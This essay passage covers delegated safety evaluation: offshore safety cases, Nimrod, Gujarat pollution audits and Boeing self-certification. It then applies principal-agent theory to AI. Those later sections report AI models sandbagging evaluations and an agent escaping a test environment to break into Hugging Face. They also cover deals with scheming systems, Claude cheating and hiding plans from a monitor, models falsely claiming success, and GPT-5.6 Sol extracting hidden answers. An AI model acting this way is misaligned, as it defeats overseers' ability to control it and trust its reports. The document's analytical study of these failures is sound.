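Britain adopted this approach to offshore oil production after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 started a series of fires that killed 167 people. Until then, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), the authorities had applied one rigid set of rules to every installation and enforced it by inspection. Inspectors had regularly visited Piper Alpha and found faults. But the energy secretary told Parliament that Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, had concluded that the system paid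 too little attention to how the operator, Occidental, managed safety (Hansard, 1990).

Cullen recommended that operators identify the major hazards on their own platforms and show how they control them. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Operators would also audit their own safety management, and the regulator would check those audits. *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls the duty to prepare and submit a safety case the central recommendation of Cullen's report.

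The argument for this arrangement is the usual one for delegating to an expert. An operator knows its equipment and working practices better than a visiting inspector can, and a uniform rule will miss a hazard that exists on only one platform. Mansfield (1992) describes the new rules as setting goals for operators, who were to be "self-regulating" in safety.

Somebody still has to judge what the operators write. In the parliamentary debate, the opposition's Frank Dobson said eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. The energy secretary replied that he had 60 inspectors, presumably counting a wider group of staff, but admitted he had trouble recruiting them, even after raising their pay by 23%. The companies the regulator supervised needed people with the same skills.

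### How the Nimrod safety case missed the danger

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a risk that came from design decisions and modifications made from the 1960s onwards.

The aircraft had a safety case, completed 18 months before the accident. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009) by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He called it the best opportunity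 to prevent the accident.

BAE Systems manufactured the aircraft, so it had an obvious stake in the result. But Haddon-Cave gives a broader explanation for the failure. In the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he writes that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. This looks more like a lack of effort than a conflict over goals. As in Che and Kartik's model, an expert who already agrees with the principal about the facts has less reason to investigate.

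In a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for being long, obscure and written on the assumption that the system is safe. The format encourages this because the writer must argue for a conclusion chosen in advance. He had proposed calling them "risk cases" and keeping them short and "home-grown". According to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. The government also set up a separate regulator for military aviation in 2010.

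### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

Accident reports can't show how often delegated evaluation fails, because nobody investigates the cases where it worked. A second experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives better evidence. Alongside their experiment on inspections, the researchers worked with the same environmental regulator to change how auditors measure industrial pollution.

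Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they chose and paid. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often left out some of the measurements.

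The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000. Late in that year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old system. The figures in the table are calculated from the study's estimates.

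| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 10% | 9% |

If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they caught about 35% of excessive readings under the old system and 86% under the new one. These rates are close to those of the two tests in the regulator's example. Of the readings that passed, 34% were false under the old system and 8% under the new one. Some of the mismatches may be innocent, because pollution varies and the rechecks usually came several days later, but chance would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

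In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more readings above the limit under the new one. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

Plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

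### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually, but under an authorisation Boeing received in 2009, the company chose them itself and they reported to its managers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved in certifying it to assess it independently. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development,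 but the FAA received information about it in fragments. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees that makers of large aircraft select for this work, and managers who interfere with them now risk a fine. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the assessment of a critical system. These changes strengthened supervision, but the engineers are still Boeing employees and so still have a financial tie to the company.

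In 2019, the FAA also took over the final inspection and certification of each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. The inspectors check whether Boeing built the aircraft to the approved design, not whether the design is safe. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA can therefore compare the findings of Boeing's inspectors with those of its own.

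### When delegated evaluation can work

Gujarat's reform combined several measures, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the experiment had no randomised comparison for it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on each other. A fixed fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Auditors who are paid more may still take bribes if nobody rechecks their work.

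Rechecks also let a principal tell a strong test from a weak one. Suppose the regulator retests 50 systems that have passed, using her own test, which catches 90% of unsafe systems. She should find about seven unsafe systems if the manufacturer used the 30% test, but only about one if it used the 90% test. This works only if her test doesn't miss the same systems as the manufacturer's, so she gains little by repeating the manufacturer's procedure.

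She also needs to know how often the manufacturer ran its test. An unsafe system has a one in ten chance of passing the 90% test. If the manufacturer runs the test ten times, with independent results, and reports only the best one, an unsafe system has a 65% chance of passing, so the strong test catches only 35% of unsafe systems. Medical research has rules against this. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that major journals accept a randomised clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and that companies must submit drug trial designs to the American drug regulator in advance.

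Liability can replace some of this supervision, but the penalties may have to be very large. By switching from the 30% test to the 90% test, the manufacturer loses 12 approvals out of 100, all for unsafe systems. It will switch only if the penalty it expects for each of those systems exceeds the value of an approval. If only one unsafe system in ten ever causes an accident that somebody traces to it, the penalty must be more than ten times that value. If the regulator instead rechecks a fifth of approved systems with a 90% test, she will find 18% of the unsafe ones, so a penalty of six times the value of an approval is enough, even without counting accidents.

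Penalties after the event have a mixed record. A court fined Occidental over a fatal accident in which its system for authorising maintenance work had broken down, and the government's investigation found possible failings in the same system behind the later Piper Alpha disaster. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS. Most of that was compensation for airlines, and the agreement came more than two years after the first crash.

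All these measures require the principal to have some expertise, or access to experts who don't depend on the agent. She needs less than she would to do the whole evaluation herself. Gujarat's colleges, for example, repeated only a fifth of the readings. But she must be able to recognise a weak test and understand a safety case. Haddon-Cave calls an organisation that keeps this ability an "intelligent customer". He also warns that outsourcing can erode an organisation's skills and may be impossible to reverse. A principal may therefore have to keep doing some evaluations herself, even when the agent could do them better, so that her staff can still judge the rest.

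## Whether an AI system fits the theory of the biased expert

Every expert discussed so far has been a person or an organisation made up of people. The same theory covers an AI system only if the system knows something the principal doesn't, and its goals differ from hers in a stable way that she roughly knows. The system must also respond to discretion as a reward. The principal must be able to limit its options, see which one it chose, and commit herself not to overrule it.

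Economists have begun to model AI systems as biased experts. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) puts an AI system in the surgeon's place, with the same squared losses and bias b as the running model.

### Misalignment as an incomplete contract

A surgeon brings his own preferences to the job, but an AI system's preferences can differ from its developers' even though they build it to do what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains this divergence with the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what an agent earns for every action in every situation. Real contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything. Developers who train a system by scoring its actions leave gaps in the scoring for much the same reasons.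 For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. A worker carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention, because she expects that breaking it would cost her money or damage her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need some way to consult outside norms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, which can produce far too many different outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

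The comparison fits these models less well in one respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield equate a system's goal with the reward its designers wrote down, but a language model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust its behaviour through further training. Bergemann and colleagues accept that the preferences that emerge from this process are often opaque, so developers can't work out the bias b by reading the reward. They also suggest reading "AI preferences" as shorthand for coherent choices. On that reading, the theory requires the system's choices to be coherent but makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

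### Whether the bias is stable and known

An incoherent system acts as if it had different goals under different prompts or at different times. The theory may still apply to such a system. If its bias b flipped between 0.2 and −0.2 from one prompt to the next, a floor and a ceiling would protect the principal as well as they protected the legislature that didn't know which way future officials would lean.

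A bias that changes between testing and use does more damage. Suppose the bias b appears to be 0.1 in testing, so the principal sets a ceiling of 0.90 and expects to lose 0.009. If b is actually 0.4 in use, she loses 0.102, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring the system.

Some evidence suggests that models are rigid rather than erratic. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested whether a legitimate change of context, such as a crisis or pressure from competitors, would reverse four models' recommendations in 20 scenarios with two options each. Two of the four were the same model before and after the training that instils the vendor's values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In another task, this training also changed how the model prioritised different groups of stakeholders.

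A rigid bias is at least predictable, but a company that buys a model with such a bias did not choose the model's values and cannot easily inspect them. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the company delegates to a system whose limits the vendor has already set. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model's values as a hidden characteristic. Agency theorists recommend screening agents for such characteristics before hiring them. But screening in short scenarios may reveal little about how a system will behave during days of independent work.

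As with human experts, a principal who doesn't know an AI system's bias, b, can set one limit that allows for all the values she considers possible. Bergemann and colleagues measure interpretability by how precisely the designer knows b. They find that greater interpretability and a smaller average bias can substitute for each other when she sets the limits, but each is worth more when she also has the other.

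### What the system knows and what it may do

AI systems often know things their users don't, but developers have trouble finding out how much they know. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A developer runs evaluations and then decides what to permit. Suppose strong systems have a bias b of 0.1 and weak ones 0.3. The developer sets a ceiling of 0.90 for systems that pass and 0.70 for those that fail, so a strong system has good reason to show what it can do.

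If strong systems have the larger bias, the principal would like to give them a lower ceiling than weak ones, but a strong system could then gain freedom by failing the evaluation. The best she can do is offer every system the same permissions, and she learns nothing from the evaluation. Researchers have occasionally found models deliberately underperforming in evaluations. A hostile system can also hide what it knows about the world. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which models an AI that may be aligned or adversarial, shows that an adversarial AI can suppress useful evidence by reporting that the evidence is uninformative.

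Software can block an AI system's action before it happens, so limiting the system's options seems easier than limiting a surgeon's. An operator can let an agent read files but not delete them. But these limits hold only as long as the software works. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking skills. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the agent was still pursuing its assigned objective and kept looking for solutions to the test after the barriers around it had failed.

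Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions, far more detail than a surgeon's notes would contain. But even a complete record of what a system did doesn't show whether it was right to do it. DeBardeleben describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening an error tolerance. This would hide a real fault in the physics, but the log would show only an ordinary change of settings. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that observing an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intent either.

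### Delegating any decision or only some

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how much misalignment a principal can accept when she is uncertain about the system. They describe the system by three properties: accuracy is how well its beliefs match the facts, alignment is how closely its goals match hers, and reach is the range of decisions and options available to it, which may differ from those available to her.

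The main theorem concerns a principal who would delegate any decision to the system. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the system believes and values, the system must prefer it too. If they still disagreed about even one pair of options, she might face a choice between just those two, and she would regret having delegated it.

The surgeon with a b of 0.2 fails this test. The patient gains by giving him full freedom when every operation is available. But if the hospital offers only operations 0.8 and 1, she loses more by letting him choose (0.179) than by choosing 0.8 herself (0.173).

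Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal thinks rain is 50% likely. Her agent always says 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it isn't. She will be able to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. If the price is 0.50, the agent buys only when it will rain, which earns her 0.25 on average, whereas on her own she would break even. If the price is below 0.40 or above 0.60, the agent makes the same choice she would have made. She should therefore let the agent decide at any price, even though she would sometimes disagree with its choice if she heard its forecast. A 60% forecast, for example, would tell her that rain was certain, so she would want to buy even at 0.90, but the agent would refuse.

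Better information can still fail to make up for misaligned goals. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and earns 2.00 on average. Bob can first look into a different box and rule out one of the three amounts. But if Alice's box is opened, he gets either 4 more than Alice or 3 less, with equal probability, and he knows which.

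If Bob gets 4 more, he opens the box whatever he has seen, and Alice earns 2.00. If he gets 3 less, he opens it only after ruling out −5. That happens a third of the time, and Alice's average falls to 1.83. Delegating therefore earns her about 1.92, so she should keep the decision. (The printed scores in the paper lead to the same choice, but they count avoided losses as gains, contrary to its own definition.)

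If Bob shared Alice's goals, she would earn 2.33. She would earn the same if his payoff were up to 1.5 lower than hers or less than 1 higher, because biases that small never change what he does. Whether misalignment matters therefore depends on both its size and the decision being made.

An agent's reach, meaning the options available to it, can matter more than both its accuracy and its alignment. Herrmann and colleagues suppose that Alice can use only three boxes while Bob can use five, including two that never contain a loss. They have the same beliefs and goals, and each box is equally likely to come up, but she earns 0.67 on average and he earns 1.90. He could keep up to 1.23 per decision for himself and still leave her better off. But reach can also make matters worse, for example if an AI system can manipulate people or enter high-stakes negotiations that its principal would never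 have faced.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides always maximise expected value, which they admit is rarely true of neural networks. They argue that delegating every decision would be even harder to justify with less orderly systems. That is plausible, but the more encouraging result also needs support, because a principal can't estimate her gain from delegating one kind of task if the system behaves erratically. She could try the system on many small decisions and tally the results, though Herrmann and colleagues note that this is less useful when the stakes are high.

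### Whether an AI system can withhold effort

The burden of effort that justified giving international staff discretion has no obvious counterpart in a language model. A surgeon who skips a biopsy gets home earlier, but a model saves no time for itself by thinking less. The operator pays for the computing and can limit how much the model uses.

A system might still do worse than it could. Training that rewards quick answers may teach it to stop early, a problem that better training could correct. Or poor work may serve the system's own goals. In the budget example, the manager with a b of 0.32 refused the owner's preferred ceiling even when the work took no effort, because he liked the old system. An AI system might similarly do poor safety research if the results would constrain its successors. More discretion might win its cooperation, but giving a system more discretion is also riskiest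 when it has strong goals of its own.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested incentives directly in 240 runs, using two models and 60 tasks with checkable results. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su compares such allocations to pay and authority at work, but more resources can improve results whether or not the model treats them as a reward. The experiment involved no real payments, so it can't show how a model would respond to an offer it had good reason to believe.

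*How to Count AIs* (2026) claims that AI agents already respond to outside incentives, including legal ones such as liability, and offers an interactive simulation as evidence. It says a penalty works if it affects the agent's progress toward its goal and the agent learns of it. The agent doesn't need to want a reward. An agent that manages a client's money should avoid fines because they reduce the client's wealth, even if it doesn't care what happens to itself.

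DeBardeleben doubts that penalties can deter today's AI systems as they deter employees. A system has no career or professional standing to lose, and most deployed systems lack lasting preferences about their own future. Developers could try to create such preferences, but he warns that a system with them might resist being shut down or hide its defects.

Developers can also reward an AI system in training, whereas the principals in the formal models couldn't pay their experts. Bergemann and colleagues point out that larger rewards in training need not cost any money. If developers can judge the work, they can train a system to do it well and don't need to give it discretion in exchange for effort. But if they can't judge the work, they may reward work that only looks good.

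### Paying a misaligned system

Some researchers propose paying misaligned systems to cooperate. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, is an early version of this proposal. A schemer here is a system so misaligned that it conspires against people. *Linkpost making deals with early schemers* explains that a system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal. A weaker one may have no better option than to reveal its misalignment in return for payment.

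The smallest share of resources a system would accept instead of trying to seize them all depends partly on its attitude to risk. Suppose an attempt has an even chance of success and leaves the system with nothing if it fails. A system that values resources in proportion to their amount will accept no less than half, but one that values them in proportion to the square root of their amount will accept a quarter. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that sufficiently risk-averse systems would need only small payments, and that such risk aversion could leave well-aligned systems just as useful.

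*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* compares three things people might buy. The last column of the table gives the paper's rough guesses at the value of each.

| What people would buy | Consistency the system needs | When people can check it | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of misalignment | One conversation may be enough | Usually at once | Medium |
| Useful work | Possibly many copies in many settings | At once for easy tasks, much later for others | Medium to high |
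| A promise not to take over | Nearly all copies in high-stakes settings, for a long time | Probably only in hindsight | Low to medium |

A deal between people and an AI system can fail because the two sides have too little to gain. A company can't promise a share of humanity's future resources, and if systems improve quickly, there may be only a short period when a system is capable enough to be worth making a deal with but not so capable that it would refuse. If a system prefers something people can provide very easily, it may be wrong to withhold it, but once the system has it unconditionally, people have nothing left to offer.

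Under the taxonomy, incoherence doesn't rule out every deal. If one copy of a model hands over evidence for immediate payment, it doesn't matter whether the other copies would have agreed. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, says that AI systems only have to act as though they can make deals, whether or not they have inner experiences. The same article warns that paying for evidence of past scheming could encourage a system to scheme and keep the evidence. Peter Salib, a law professor, adds that confessing may be a bad deal for the system, because its developers may then modify it or hold it back.

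Transformer also reports a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave an older model, Claude 3 Opus, the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering the chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. The model may have responded to being told that it could object rather than to the payment. The test also provides little evidence about whether payment would make a system work harder on a difficult task.

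### Whether either side can keep its promises

An operator who lets an agent act at machine speed can't overrule it in time, so she is as committed to its decisions as a patient under anaesthesia is to the surgeon's. But she can retrain or delete the system afterwards, which makes her promises about its future hard to believe. An AI system that remembers nothing between conversations can't punish a broken promise by withdrawing its cooperation, as a division manager can. In Su's model, an agent keeps working hard only if its identity and memory persist.

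Developers also control much of what a system believes. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that this makes it hard for people to negotiate credibly with the system, because developers can train false beliefs into it or make it a fake offer to see whether it will confess. Even a system that believed it had received a real payment might expect to lose it, because it has no legal right to own property.

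The taxonomy therefore favours small payments that the system can verify immediately and nobody can take back. Transformer describes a proposal for AI companies to mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate systems they have deceived for a safety test. But companies would have to use the tag truthfully every time, and many current tests work only if the system can't tell that the situation is artificial.

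The system's promises may not last either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) studies agreements between people and AI systems as the systems gradually become more independent. A system that keeps an agreement while it needs people may have no reason to keep it later, and people may not know how capable it has become. In the paper's model, people can halt the transition after the first period. If they wait until they can no longer take back the authority they gave, they are no longer the principal by the definition Hawkins and colleagues use.

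## Delegating evaluation and safety-case design to AI systems

AI developers already use AI systems to look for faults in other AI systems, because people can't read everything the systems produce. For the same reason, people find it hard to tell how good these checks are.

### What developers already delegate

OpenAI has its strongest models attack the closed environments in which it trains new ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of models that try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers also inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.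 If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, OpenAI expects human teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

At Anthropic, Claude proposes and tests remedies for other models' misbehaviour. The company also relies on its own models to measure how much they contribute to its work. Based on their ratings, it reported in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development.

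People still sign overall risk assessments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that misaligned actions by the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. But in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) sketch a later stage in which AI agents increasingly write such assessments.

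### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. They include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

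Five copies of Claude work on one problem for up to 48 hours. Each reads a survey of the literature and the other copies' results, then writes up a method before seeing how well it works. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores the model on three to five public benchmarks. The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve results on all of them. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average.

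Claude has wide discretion over the method but almost none over the test. It never sees the test questions, and it may not train the target model on a stronger model's output. Chen and colleagues reject any method that significantly harms the target's general abilities, and they keep one benchmark completely hidden from Claude.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved performance on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

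For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers averaged 20%. The best human did much better than the human average, and Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

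The researchers had no chance to revise their methods, whereas Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well that method works. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable. They think people should choose the benchmarks and refine the promising methods found by AI systems, which cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

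In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result needs more caution than the others because the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise came from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The main experiment used Petri as a separate test at the end.

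Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, Claude had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark in its training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But these are only the cases the monitor caught, and the same model had devised the methods and approved the code. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that future models might not.

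An earlier version on Anthropic's blog had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title adds "well-characterized", an important restriction because Claude could only work on failures that somebody had already learned to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

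### Why a sincere assessment can still be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that automated safety research could produce a convincing case that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The agents and their human colleagues must estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective.

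The argument's premise is that estimating how safe an AI system is depends on tasks that are hard to check. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to test substitutes, such as its honesty in artificial situations, and then judge what good behaviour there implies about how it would behave in real ones. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one estimate. People make systematic errors when judging whether someone has done either task well.

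Agents trained on human feedback learn to produce work that people approve of, but on a hard-to-check task, approval doesn't show that the work is correct. The errors that remain after training are therefore likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a draft assessment contains ten errors and reviewers catch eight, leaving two. An agent trained on the reviewers' approval learns to avoid those eight, so its drafts contain only the other two and the reviewers find nothing. The approved assessment still has the same two errors, but the principal sees a clean review and may decide that she needs fewer reviewers.

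Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones for other reasons too. An agent may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it. It can produce far more research than people can review carefully, and eventually it may use arguments they can't follow. Current models already misreport their work when a task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

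The final premise is that safety research can't rely on later experiments to expose such errors, as most sciences can, because a developer may deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake. So agents would have to do hard-to-check tasks well the first time. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check, but couldn't confirm that the skill carries over without judging the agents' work on the hard tasks. Or they could break a hard task into smaller ones, but some of these would still require difficult judgements, and somebody would have to combine the answers.

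Unlike the surgeon in the running model, the agents in this argument may want what the principal wants but be wrong about the state without realising it. Suppose the surgeon has a bias b of 0.2 and works under the usual ceiling of 0.80, but half of his findings are noise and he trusts them all. The patient expects an average loss of 0.029, but her actual average loss is 0.083, the same as if she had ignored him.

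### Ten checks with one blind spot

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong.

Suppose ten checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it once in ten billion cases. If there is also a 5% chance that the flaw falls in a blind spot shared by all the checks, all ten miss it about one time in twenty.

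| Number of checks | Chance that all miss the flaw, independent errors | Chance that all miss it, 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

With the blind spot, going from two checks to ten reduces the risk by only one percentage point, to 5%. Adding one check of a different kind reduces it to 1.5%, even if that check misses 30% of flaws, as long as it doesn't share the other ten's blind spot.

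The overall assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if every result in it is accurate. If one system in five is dangerous and safe systems always pass, a principal who treats ten passes as independent will put the chance that the system is dangerous at one in 40 billion. Allowing for a 5% chance of a blind spot, it is about one in 80. That figure depends almost entirely on the 5%, which somebody had to guess. With 1% instead, it would be one in 400, and with 20%, one in 21.

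The principal could try to measure the blind spot by planting flaws. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team hide errors in a body of research while another looks for them with help from AI agents. But even if each planted flaw had a 5% chance of escaping all ten checks, a test with 50 planted flaws would have an 8% chance of catching them all. And people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

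### The case for automating anyway

Chen and colleagues accept that automated research can be dangerous on hard-to-check tasks and limit theirs to problems where they can use benchmarks to determine whether a method works. This answers the worry that an agent will persuade reviewers to accept a bad method. Someone must still judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, which is the first of the hard-to-check judgements in Bowkis and colleagues' argument. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits help, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these are also only substitutes for real use.

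Speed is another argument for delegation. Anthropic says automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. If people can't assess new systems fast enough, the alternative to a flawed automated assessment may be a hurried human one. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research also contains undetected errors. So a principal should compare the AI system with the reviewers she could actually get. This argument is weaker if she could also slow down.

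Developers also get more feedback from real use than the argument suggests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This kind of correction works if people notice milder failures before serious ones of the same kind occur. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a failure that gives no such warning, or that a system hides until it is too late, and experience with mild failures can't rule that out.

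In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) treats visible misbehaviour as fairly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misconduct, but OpenAI noticed and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

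METR's evaluation also shows how much discretion a grader can have. METR gives a model a set of coding tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the set had more than 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

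| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
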